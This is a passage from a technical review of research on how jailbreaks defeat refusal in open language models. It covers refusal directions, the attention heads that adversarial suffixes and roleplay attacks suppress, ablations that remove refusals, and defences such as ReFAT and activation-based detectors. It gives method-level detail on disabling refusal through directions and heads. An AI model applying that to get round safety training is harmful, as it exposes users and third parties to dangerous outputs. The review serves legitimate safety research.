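An allowed edit could be adding a jailbreak prompt to the dataset. The guarantee would then mean that this addition does not change the circuit, but the circuit might still not explain how the model responds to the jailbreak. If the original dataset contains only plain requests, a circuit can be stable and still leave out the components that matter under attack.

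### Scoring refusal

All of these tests depend on correctly labeling which answers are refusals. The simplest method, which Arditi and colleagues used, is to search for stock refusal phrases. This can miss refusals in unusual words, particularly if the model stays in character during a roleplay attack. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because the model opens with a refusal phrase before complying, or because a character in a story says "I cannot" partway through.

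Phrase matching can also count a broken model as compliant. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a search for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ablating the first attention layer made the model produce the same garbage for harmful and harmless prompts. This brought the measured refusal rate down to zero, which could be mistaken for evidence that the layer was responsible for refusal. The study therefore requires an intervention to turn refusals into coherent harmful answers without doing comparable damage on harmless prompts. By this standard, it found no compact circuit of attention heads or layers, though it did not test the MLP layers.

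Arditi and colleagues' quick measure of refusal uses only the first token of the answer. An attacker can dictate that token through a prefill or a roleplay instruction, and the model could still refuse a sentence later, so the score has to cover more of the answer.

A more careful approach combines several judgements. *CRaFT* (2026) uses a safety classifier and a language model as a judge. The judge labels whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 0 to 5, which helps separate a useful harmful answer from a vague one. Classifiers and judges make mistakes too, so people should read at least the answers that seem to contradict the explanation. In the invented example, if 6 of the 10 unexplained compliances turned out to be unusually worded refusals, the explanation would be right 92 times instead of 86.

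### The comparison a refusal study needs

Many studies compare plain harmful requests with successful attacks. These prompts differ in wording and length as well as in the model's answer, so wording or length could explain a difference that a study attributes to the change in answer. A sound study needs four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Model's answer | Refusal signal the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
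| Harmful request, plain | Refuses | Strong |
| Same request, attack succeeds | Complies | Weak |
| Same request, attack fails | Refuses | Strong |
| Harmless request in the same wrapper | Complies | Weak |

The failed attack shows whether a change in the signal is related to the attack's success. If the signal falls equally in successful and failed attacks, the added text alone may cause the fall. The harmless request shows how the wrapper affects the signal when the request isn't harmful. If the signal is still strong, perhaps because the scenario mentions weapons or crime, then a strong signal in the attacked prompt may come from the scenario rather than the request.

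The successful and failed attacks should use the same request wherever possible. Otherwise, the successes may come mostly from mild requests and the failures from extreme ones, and the signal would differ between the two groups even if the attack had no effect on it. For suffix attacks, researchers can pair one request with several suffixes of similar length. For roleplay attacks, they can leave out parts of the wrapper, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* does with its eight combinations, and look for requests on which some versions succeed and others fail.

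Models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt in one run and answers it in another. The activations before the first word of the answer are identical in both runs, so they cannot be used to predict which outcome will follow. Researchers can instead generate several answers to each prompt and test whether the signal predicts how often the model refuses.

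## Do jailbreaks work by weakening the known refusal signal?

Many jailbreaks probably do work by weakening the refusal signal. In several open models, the signal drops when an attack succeeds, and restoring it makes the models refuse again. It is less clear that this explains every kind of attack, and the size of the drop is a poor predictor of which attacks work best.

### One suffix on a small model

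Arditi and colleagues studied this question in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They found an adversarial suffix that bypasses refusal on many requests, and collected 128 harmful requests that the model refuses without it. They ran each request three times: alone, with the suffix, and with a new random string of the same length. For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last token before the answer.

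The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high when random strings were added. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to roughly the level measured on 128 harmless requests. The result with random strings shows that extra text of that length doesn't weaken the signal by itself. But random strings are only a rough substitute for failed attacks, because a failed suffix from the same search would resemble the successful one much more closely.

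To find the components behind the fall, the researchers projected the output of every attention head onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on plain harmful requests. These heads contributed far less when the requests had the adversarial suffix. At the last token, they normally attend to the harmful request, but with the suffix present they attended more to the suffix and less to the request. Random strings didn't shift their attention in the same way.

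These observations suggest that the heads that normally attend to the request shift their attention to the suffix, then carry less information about the harmful words to the last token, so the refusal signal doesn't build up there. Arditi and colleagues observed each step but didn't force the attention back onto the request to see whether refusal returned. They also stress that their analysis covers a single model and a single suffix. Later studies tried suffixes on larger models, but the ones discussed below measured activations and head outputs instead of attention patterns.

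### Restoring the signal under four attacks

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) examined instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B under four attacks, none of which is a prefill attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard automated search for adversarial suffixes. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth attack uses a fixed set of templates written by people.

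They applied the attacks to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and kept the cases in which the model complied. If $A(x)$ is the attacked version of request $x$ and $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, the average shift that an attack causes over $n$ requests is

$$s_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[h^{(l)}(A(x)) - h^{(l)}(x)\Big].$$

Yu and colleagues compared this shift with the reverse of the refusal direction. The two were much more closely aligned than expected by chance for all four attacks and all three models.

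That result is weaker than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, would mean only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. The comparison also leaves out failed attacks, which may have moved the activations in much the same way. If activations near the start of the answer use as few dimensions as Reblitz-Richardson estimates, even unrelated directions will overlap there.

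The next experiment is more convincing, because it intervenes on the signal. Yu and colleagues ran the successful attacks again and reset the activations along the refusal direction to their average value on the same harmful requests without an attack:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h) + c\,\hat{r}.$$

The formula sets the amount of the refusal direction to $c$, its average on the plain requests, and leaves everything at right angles to the direction as it was under attack. All four attacks then lost most of their success, and the researchers saw no decline in the quality of the models' text.

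If an attack had worked only by disabling something that comes after the refusal signal, restoring the signal would have made no difference, so compliance in these cases depended on the signal being low. The restoration was close to fair because it put back an ordinary amount of the signal instead of an arbitrarily large one. However, requests that started with a below-average signal got back more than the attack had removed. It would also help to know whether the models refuse harmless requests in the same wrapper at this setting.

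### Practising against removal

Yu and colleagues used this finding to build a defence called Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT). They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. For some of the harmful examples, they removed the refusal direction from the activations while training the model to refuse anyway. The direction changes as the model learns, so they recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They removed the direction only during training, so the trained model runs normally.

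To justify using removal as a stand-in for real attacks, they compared the direction with 99 random vectors, measuring how much each affected the model's preference for refusing over complying. Directions from the last few layers came close to the most damaging in the set. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because random vectors usually have little to do with refusal.

The fairest control for ReFAT is ordinary refusal training, which uses the same data but does not remove the refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates in percent on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three automated judges.

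| Model and training | GCG suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
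| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training did little against suffix attacks, while ReFAT cut their success by more than half in Llama-3-8B and by over 70% in the other two models. ReFAT also helped against PAIR in all three models, but it added nothing against human templates in Gemma-7B. The ReFAT models answered harmless but dangerous-sounding requests at least as often as the models with ordinary refusal training, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing more requests.

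This result suggests that real attacks probably work at least partly by suppressing the refusal direction. The models were trained only with that direction removed, never on suffixes or rewritten requests, yet the training still helped against real attacks. It should not have helped if those attacks worked by some unrelated route.

Another possible explanation is that training against any strong internal disturbance makes refusal more robust in general. Two rival methods in the same comparison lend this some support. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) disturbs the model's input vectors, and latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the residual stream. Both search for the most harmful disturbance, and neither singles out the refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, LAT cut the success rate of suffix attacks to 9.06% and CAT cut it to 11.8%, both lower than ReFAT's 13.3%. Yet the LAT model still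 complied with 45.0% of requests when the researchers removed the refusal direction. Gemma-7B trained with CAT shows the same pattern, with rates of 14.9% under suffix attacks and 64.4% when the direction is removed.

A model can therefore resist suffixes while its refusals still depend heavily on the direction. This would fit the refusal-direction account if CAT and LAT make it harder for a suffix to lower the signal, while ReFAT teaches the model to refuse without it. Measuring the signal in the CAT and LAT models under attack would test this explanation. Training a model while removing a random direction would show how much of ReFAT's benefit comes from removing the refusal direction in particular.

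Some suffixes still worked after ReFAT. In the examples Yu and colleagues give, the successful suffix often led Llama-3-8B to answer in Italian or heavy slang. They suspect that the refusal direction, which they computed from ordinary English instructions, misses something that matters in other kinds of language.

### What happens in individual heads

In *JailbreakScope*, a 2026 conference paper that began as *JailbreakLens* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues tried to connect changes in the whole residual stream with changes in particular components. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B under seven attacks. Besides GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, they used GPTFuzz, which mutates human-written templates; DeepInception, which places the request inside a layered fictional scenario; ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and nests it in a task such as filling in a table;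 and CodeChameleon, which turns the request into a coding problem.

Their method doesn't use the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and translated each probe's direction into the words it most favours at either end. For Llama-2-7B these were "Sorry" and "Sure". They then scored each component by how much its output directly raises the first word over the second:

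$$R_c(x) = F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{refuse}} - F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{comply}},$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the component's output and each $u$ is the vector that the model's final matrix assigns to a word. In Llama-2-7B, head 14 in layer 21 did most to produce refusal words on harmful requests, and head 4 in layer 26 did most to produce agreeable ones on harmless requests. The same two heads came out on top in Vicuna-7B, which is a further-trained version of Llama-2-7B.

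This score only counts direct effects on the next word, so it favours late layers. A head in the middle of the network could build the refusal signal that everything later depends on and still score close to zero. The two heads are therefore best thought of as turning a decision into words.

The next table shows how strongly each model's refusal head responded to each attack. He and colleagues scaled the values so that a plain harmful request gives 1.

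| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | -0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
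| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones, but their data support only the second claim. The affirmative head rose above its level on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of attack and model. In 8 of the 35, including four in Vicuna-7B, the refusal head stayed at 95% or more of its normal strength. He and colleagues also note that GCG didn't lower the refusal head in Llama-2-7B, in contrast to the collapse that Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen 1.8B. The two teams used different models and suffixes and selected their heads differently, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

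The PAIR result in Llama-2-7B has a simpler explanation. When He and colleagues decoded the activations for a PAIR prompt, they found refusal words all the way to the last layer, which means the model was about to begin with a refusal. Some successful jailbreaks in their data begin this way and turn to the harmful content a few sentences later. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words, then faded as the model began to comply. If jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal, the signal should still be strong just before an answer that opens with a refusal. These cases therefore count against that explanation only if the signal stays strong after the model starts to comply.

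He and colleagues also report a correlation between the probability that a probe assigns to the attacked prompt being safe and a combined shift in the heads. This shift increases when the affirmative head becomes more active or the refusal head becomes less active. Across attacked prompts, the correlation was 0.79 in Llama-2-7B, 0.77 in Llama-2-13B, 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.64 in Vicuna-7B and 0.72 in Vicuna-13B. Squaring these values shows that one quantity accounts for between 41% and 62% of the variation in the other.

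The combined shift adds two changes together, so the correlation can't show that weaker refusal is responsible. In Llama-2-7B, GCG raised the sum by 1.01 compared with a plain harmful request, all of it from the affirmative head. GPTFuzz raised it by a similar amount, 0.81, but 0.72 of that came from the refusal head. Both of the correlated quantities are measured inside the model, so the correlation also doesn't show whether either one determines if an attack succeeds. Yu and colleagues' evidence was causal because it included a resetting step, but He and colleagues' main experiments only observe the heads under attack.

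### One mechanism or several?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, argue that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests, using Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B Chat and MPT 7B Chat. For each of the more effective types, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between the activations for the attacked and plain versions of the same request, measured at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer.

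Vectors from quite different attacks were similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. They were also largely interchangeable. When the researchers subtracted one attack type's vector from the activations during previously successful attacks of all types, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. The vector from GCG suffixes, which look like gibberish, reduced it to 0% in the three models where they could build one. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the attacks successful, and some of the failures were broken answers rather than refusals. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain request also often made the model comply. In Vicuna 13B, it did so for 34% to 83% of requests, compared with 3% for the random vector.

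The experiment shows that the attacks share a component that affects the answer, but not that they all produce compliance in the same way. In each model, most of the chosen attack types succeeded on more than half of the requests, so many of the pairs used to compute a jailbreak vector probably contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Attacks that turn refusal into compliance will share part of that contrast, however they do it. Subtracting the vector may therefore push the model back towards refusing, much as adding the refusal direction does. If so, it should also produce refusals when the request in the jailbreak wrapper is harmless, which would be worth checking. This explanation fits less well for the attack types that usually failed. In Vicuna 13B, one of them succeeded on only 26% of requests, yet subtracting its vector left just 3% of the previously successful attacks working.

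In the version published in 2026, Ball and colleagues still word their conclusion cautiously, writing that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) come to the opposite view. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and ran them on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts using attack methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in the Llama and Ministral models and at least 70% of the time in Gemma and Qwen.

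Kirch and colleagues tested whether this carried over to an unseen attack by training on nine of the ten most successful attacks and testing on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only the Mistral model did consistently better. They infer that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, and that no single direction explains them all.

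A probe's failure to transfer to a new attack is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may appear. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe can do well on familiar attacks just by identifying which attack was used. That doesn't help with an unfamiliar attack, even if the model also contains a shared signal that would have worked. The probes may also have had too few successful attacks to learn from. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on only 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42. The best attack on the Mistral model succeeded more than 90% of the time, which provided many more examples and could be why its probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues point instead to the model's lack of safety fine-tuning, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

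Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' behaviour. Pushing the activations towards patterns that a probe linked to successful jailbreaks nearly doubled the rate of compliance with plain harmful requests, and pushing them the other way made the models refuse more. Non-linear probes, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures, had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. These features therefore influence whether the models comply, but because the test used plain requests, it can't show that any given attack works through them.

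The two studies are compatible if attacks start from different features of the prompt and end by weakening the same signal. A probe trained on successes and failures could pick up the differences at the start, while averaging over many requests could reveal what the attacks share at the end. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives some further support for a common element. This defence flags a prompt as a jailbreak when it activates both a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" concept inside the model, then strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak one. This lowered the average success rate of various attacks from 61% to 2%. The detection method also implies that some harm signal is still present in jailbreak prompts.

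A more direct test is to take a direction found on plain requests and, without changing it, check whether it predicts which attacks succeed. Ball and colleagues did part of this test. They computed what they call a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. They showed that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, so it behaves like a refusal direction. Most successful jailbreaks lowered activations along this vector, strongly in Vicuna 13B and only slightly in MPT 7B.

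But the size of the drop didn't match how well the attacks worked. An attack that hides the request among several poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen 14B, an attack that casts the model as an evil confidant caused a fairly small drop and succeeded 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing this signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model, and they describe this part of their work as correlational. They also measured the drop only on successful attempts, so within a single type of attack, the signal could still be weaker when attempts succeed than when they fail.

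## Does the model still recognise harm when it complies?

Models often still recognise harm when they comply, particularly under adversarial suffixes. In open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, these suffixes usually lower the refusal signal while a harm signal remains. But some requests that attackers reword or disguise produce little harm signal. This matters for the refusal-direction explanation because a direction built from plain requests mixes harm with refusal, so a drop along it could mean that the model no longer registers the harm or only that it no longer refuses.

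### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last of the assistant-start tokens, which mark where the reply begins, in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Both positions can attend to the whole request, but without the assistant-start tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models therefore seem to do part of the refusal computation only at those final tokens.

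To find out what each position represents, the researchers used requests on which harm and refusal come apart. Some were harmful requests that the models answered, mostly from a collection called Sorry-Bench. Others were harmless questions from XSTest that the models wrongly refused, usually because they contain words such as "kill" or "strangle". For an activation $h$ at layer $l$, the score is

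$$s^{l}(h) = \cos\big(h,\, \mu^{l}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h,\, \mu^{l}_{\text{answered harmless}}\big),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of one group at the same token position. A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones.

Averaged over all layers, the score measures harm at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last assistant-start token, which ends the template. At the instruction token, the harmful requests that the models answered mostly scored as harmful, and the harmless questions they refused mostly scored as harmless. At the assistant-start token, the answered harmful requests mostly scored as harmless, and the refused harmless questions mostly scored as harmful.

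The result for wrongly refused questions is a little weaker than it looks, because the average for harmless requests included other XSTest questions. The refused questions may lie close to that average partly because they share a style with those other questions. The answered harmful requests don't have this problem, since most of them came from a different collection than the harmful requests used for the average.

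### Separating the two by intervention

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction by subtracting the model's average hidden state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction. When they added this direction to harmless requests, Llama-3 refused up to 94% of them, compared with 100% when they added the refusal direction. The effect was much smaller in Llama-2 and Qwen2. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2.

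Because both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals can't show that they do different things. The researchers therefore asked Qwen2 and Llama-3, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm would lead to an agreeable word instead of a refusal.

| Request | Usual answer | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
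|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harm direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harm direction | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The opposite effects are good evidence that the directions differ, but they don't establish that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. The refusal direction favours words like "No" however harmful the request seems, so if it also made a request seem more harmful, the two effects could cancel out. Answer words unrelated to refusal, such as two arbitrary letters, would allow a cleaner test. The interventions also covered different tokens. The researchers applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the added question, but they applied the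 refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect when applied to those earlier tokens alone.

### Which attacks lower the harm reading

Zhao and colleagues then took the harm and refusal readings on three kinds of successful jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, prompt templates (many of them roleplay attacks) and persuasion, which rewrites the request as a reasoned appeal. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal reading below zero, while the harm reading sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive rewrites pushed the harm reading below zero.

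Results for Latent Guard, the defence the paper proposes, show how common each case is. Latent Guard labels a prompt harmful whenever the harm reading is positive, so its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is the share that still have a positive reading. The last two columns below show how often harmless text also has a positive reading, first for the wrongly refused XSTest questions and then for safe messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations.

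| Share read as harmful | Suffix | Template | Persuasion | Refused harmless questions | Safe real messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 8.4% | 19.9% |

Suffixes left the harm reading positive in at least nine cases out of ten. This evidence is weaker for Llama-2 than for Llama-3 and Qwen2, because the Llama-2 reading is also positive for almost two thirds of safe messages. In Qwen2, nearly half of the successful templates read as harmless, but templates had no such effect in the Llama models. In the paper's template example, the harmful request comes last, so the reading is taken on the harmful words themselves. Roleplay attacks that end with further instructions could give a different result.

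Persuasion most often lowered the harm reading, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the attack misled the model. A persuasive rewrite can turn a dangerous request into a much milder one, such as a general discussion of how to prevent the same crime, and a low harm reading would then be correct. Zhao and colleagues would still count the attack as a success, because they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase. Scoring how harmful the answers were would separate these cases from those in which the model was misled.

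A low harm reading can also result from how the researchers constructed the harm direction. In Qwen2, harm directions differ by topic. The direction for hate and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other topics, whereas the corresponding refusal directions average 0.89. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Latent Guard initially recognised only 21.5% of sexual content with Qwen2, but 94.1% after the researchers added a few examples from that dataset. The activations already contained the information, but the original averages did not capture it.

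Fine-tuning the models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers also made them comply with new harmful requests, but it barely changed the harm reading on those requests. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and warn that harm and refusal may be less separate in larger models.

### Tracing the refusal direction back to heads

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* examines which attention heads lose their signal under attack and which keep it. The main experiments, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, start with the refusal direction in a middle layer (layer 14 in Llama-2 and layer 12 in Llama-3) and trace it back towards the input.

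The tracing relies on a simple fact about matrices. If a component computes $y = Wx$, then

$$\langle y, r\rangle = \langle Wx, r\rangle = \langle x, W^{\top} r\rangle.$$

The vector $W^{\top}r$ is therefore the pattern in the input that produces output along $r$. An attention head reads earlier tokens through a value matrix $W_V$ and writes its result through an output matrix $W_O$. Applying both transposes and adding up the heads $h$ in a layer gives a direction for the layer before:

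$$r^{(l-1)} = \sum_{h} \big(W_V^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top}\big(W_O^{(l,h)}\big)^{\top} r^{(l)}.$$

Each head then gets a score for how far its output at the end of the prompt points along its own traced direction. The procedure ignores the MLP layers and, in the form given, the direct route, in which a head's output stays in the residual stream until the middle layers. A head's score may therefore differ from its total effect on the refusal signal.

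The researchers collected about 10,000 attack samples, including adversarial suffixes, automated rewrites and many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with example exchanges. They paired each plain request with its attacked version and kept the pair only if the model refused the first and complied with the second. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

For every head they estimated how its scores were distributed on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful attacks, and measured the overlap between distributions:

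$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for fully separate ones. The study selected heads where harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5, then sorted them by what happened under attack.

| Heads | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed | 480 | 416 |
| Separate harmful from harmless requests | 82 | 118 |
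| Of these, little change under attack | 43 | 80 |
| Of these, weaker under attack | 20 | 21 |
| Of these, stronger under attack | 19 | 17 |

The study calls the heads that weaken "adversarially compromised heads" and those that strengthen "safety-aligned heads". More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

"Little change" is a loose description of the largest group, because a head could shift by more than one standard deviation and still count as stable. Two bell curves of equal width have an overlap of 0.5 when their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The group sizes also depend heavily on the threshold. In Llama-3, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of compromised heads from 7 to 45.

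### What suppressing the heads shows

The researchers tested whether the compromised heads matter by suppressing them on plain harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. Attack success rose from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3 and to 83.7% in Llama-2. Suppressing the same number of random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%. In a preliminary test on Llama-3-70B with 50 requests, success rose from about 6% to about 98%.

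Weakening these heads is therefore enough to stop most refusals, but this does not show that real jailbreaks succeed for the same reason. The researchers did not restore the weakened heads during a real attack to see if refusal came back. They claim only that weakening the heads is sufficient to stop refusal, and leave open whether attacks also work in other ways. Their intervention also pushed the heads by a fixed amount instead of copying the values the heads take under attack, so it may have changed them more than any jailbreak does.

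The discarded samples could have shown whether the same heads also weaken when an attack fails, since most of them were presumably attacks that the model refused.

### How much of the signal persists?

The study concludes that attacks bypass the model's safety features without erasing them. Its main evidence is the average absolute value of middle-layer activations along the refusal direction.

| Mean absolute activity | Plain harmful request | Successful attack | Successful attack, safety-aligned heads suppressed |
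|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

Successful attacks removed 44% of the activity in Llama-2, 28% in Llama-3-8B and 11% in Llama-3-70B. Most of the signal therefore remained, though it fell considerably in the smaller models. The 70B figure comes from only 40 successful attacks.

The remaining activity is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include harmless requests. If harmless requests in Llama-2 also produced about 0.2, this measure would barely distinguish an attacked request at 0.222 from a harmless one. The measure also uses absolute values, so it treats strong activity against refusal the same as strong activity in favour of it.

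The activity of the safety-aligned heads doesn't settle whether the model still recognises harm either. The researchers traced each head's activity back to individual tokens and found that both groups of heads responded about equally to the words of the harmful request. The difference came from the text the attack added, which lowered the activity of the compromised heads by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the safety-aligned heads by about the same amount. The safety-aligned heads therefore stay active mainly in response to the attack's wording. A harmless request with the same added text might activate them just as strongly, but the researchers didn't test this when they sorted the heads.

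Better support comes from a detector that uses a much larger set of heads, chosen only because they distinguish plain harmful requests from harmless ones. It averages the most active of these heads and needs no further training of the model. On SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that includes attacks, the detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 0.976 out of 1 with Gemma-2-2B. Using the model's own refusals as the classifier gave 0.270. The activations therefore contain information about harm that the model's decision doesn't reflect.

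The detector's average score over ten benchmarks was 0.888 for Llama-3-8B and 0.752 for Llama-2-7B. It also often flagged harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, and with Llama-3-8B it let through only 41.8% of them. All the attacks came from existing benchmarks and none was designed to evade the detector, so the results don't show whether the harm signal would survive an attacker who tried to remove it.

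### Just after the harmful words

If a harm signal forms early in the prompt, the end of the prompt may be a poor place to look for it. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find which part of a request has the strongest causal effect on refusal. They wrote 40 pairs of plain requests that differ in a key word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. For each pair, they copied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's activations on the harmful request into its run on the harmless one, three layers at a time.

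Copying the activations at the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers onwards. At the next token, copying had almost no effect in the early layers but the strongest effect of all in the middle layers. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory. The layers where copying works also get deeper as the tokens get further from the harmful word, much as Tan saw in Gemma 2B.

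In a larger test with 160 pairs, copying a single token just after the harmful word made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuse more than 60% of harmless requests at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. When the researchers copied six tokens at once, the last position produced slightly more refusals. They note that the prompts were short, so the last six tokens often included the ones just after the harmful word.

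The scoring may also partly explain the weaker effect at the last token. Hu and colleagues counted only complete refusals, and some interventions produced "I'm" but then "happy" instead of "sorry". Activations copied at the last token strongly influence the first word of the answer, but later words can still draw on the harmless request through attention. This makes a full refusal harder to produce from the last token, even if the decision to refuse is present there.

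None of the tracing used jailbreaks, but for suffix attacks, part of the answer follows from how attention works in these models. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations at the harmful words before it. Any harm signal there persists whether or not the attack succeeds. Text placed before the request can change those activations.

To test whether signs of harm persist in the model's activations during a jailbreak, Hu and colleagues trained a detector called SALO, a small network that scans the middle layers' activations at every token of the prompt. They trained it on about 5,500 ordinary prompts, with known jailbreaks removed, and set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that used only a fixed direction at the last token caught 50.4% of plain harmful requests but none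 of those with an adversarial suffix. SALO caught 88.3% of the requests with a suffix.

These detection rates cover all attacks, including those the model refused, but they still give a lower limit on how often the detector flagged requests the model complied with. For instance, suffix attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 55.4% of the time, and SALO missed 3.5% of all attacks. Even if every attack it missed succeeded, SALO flagged at least 94% of the successful ones (51.9 out of 55.4). The last column below gives this lower limit for each model. AutoDAN is the evolved jailbreak prompt described earlier.

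| Model and attack | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks SALO missed | Least possible share of successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, suffix | 28.8% | 11.7% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 44.4% | 1.2% | 97% |
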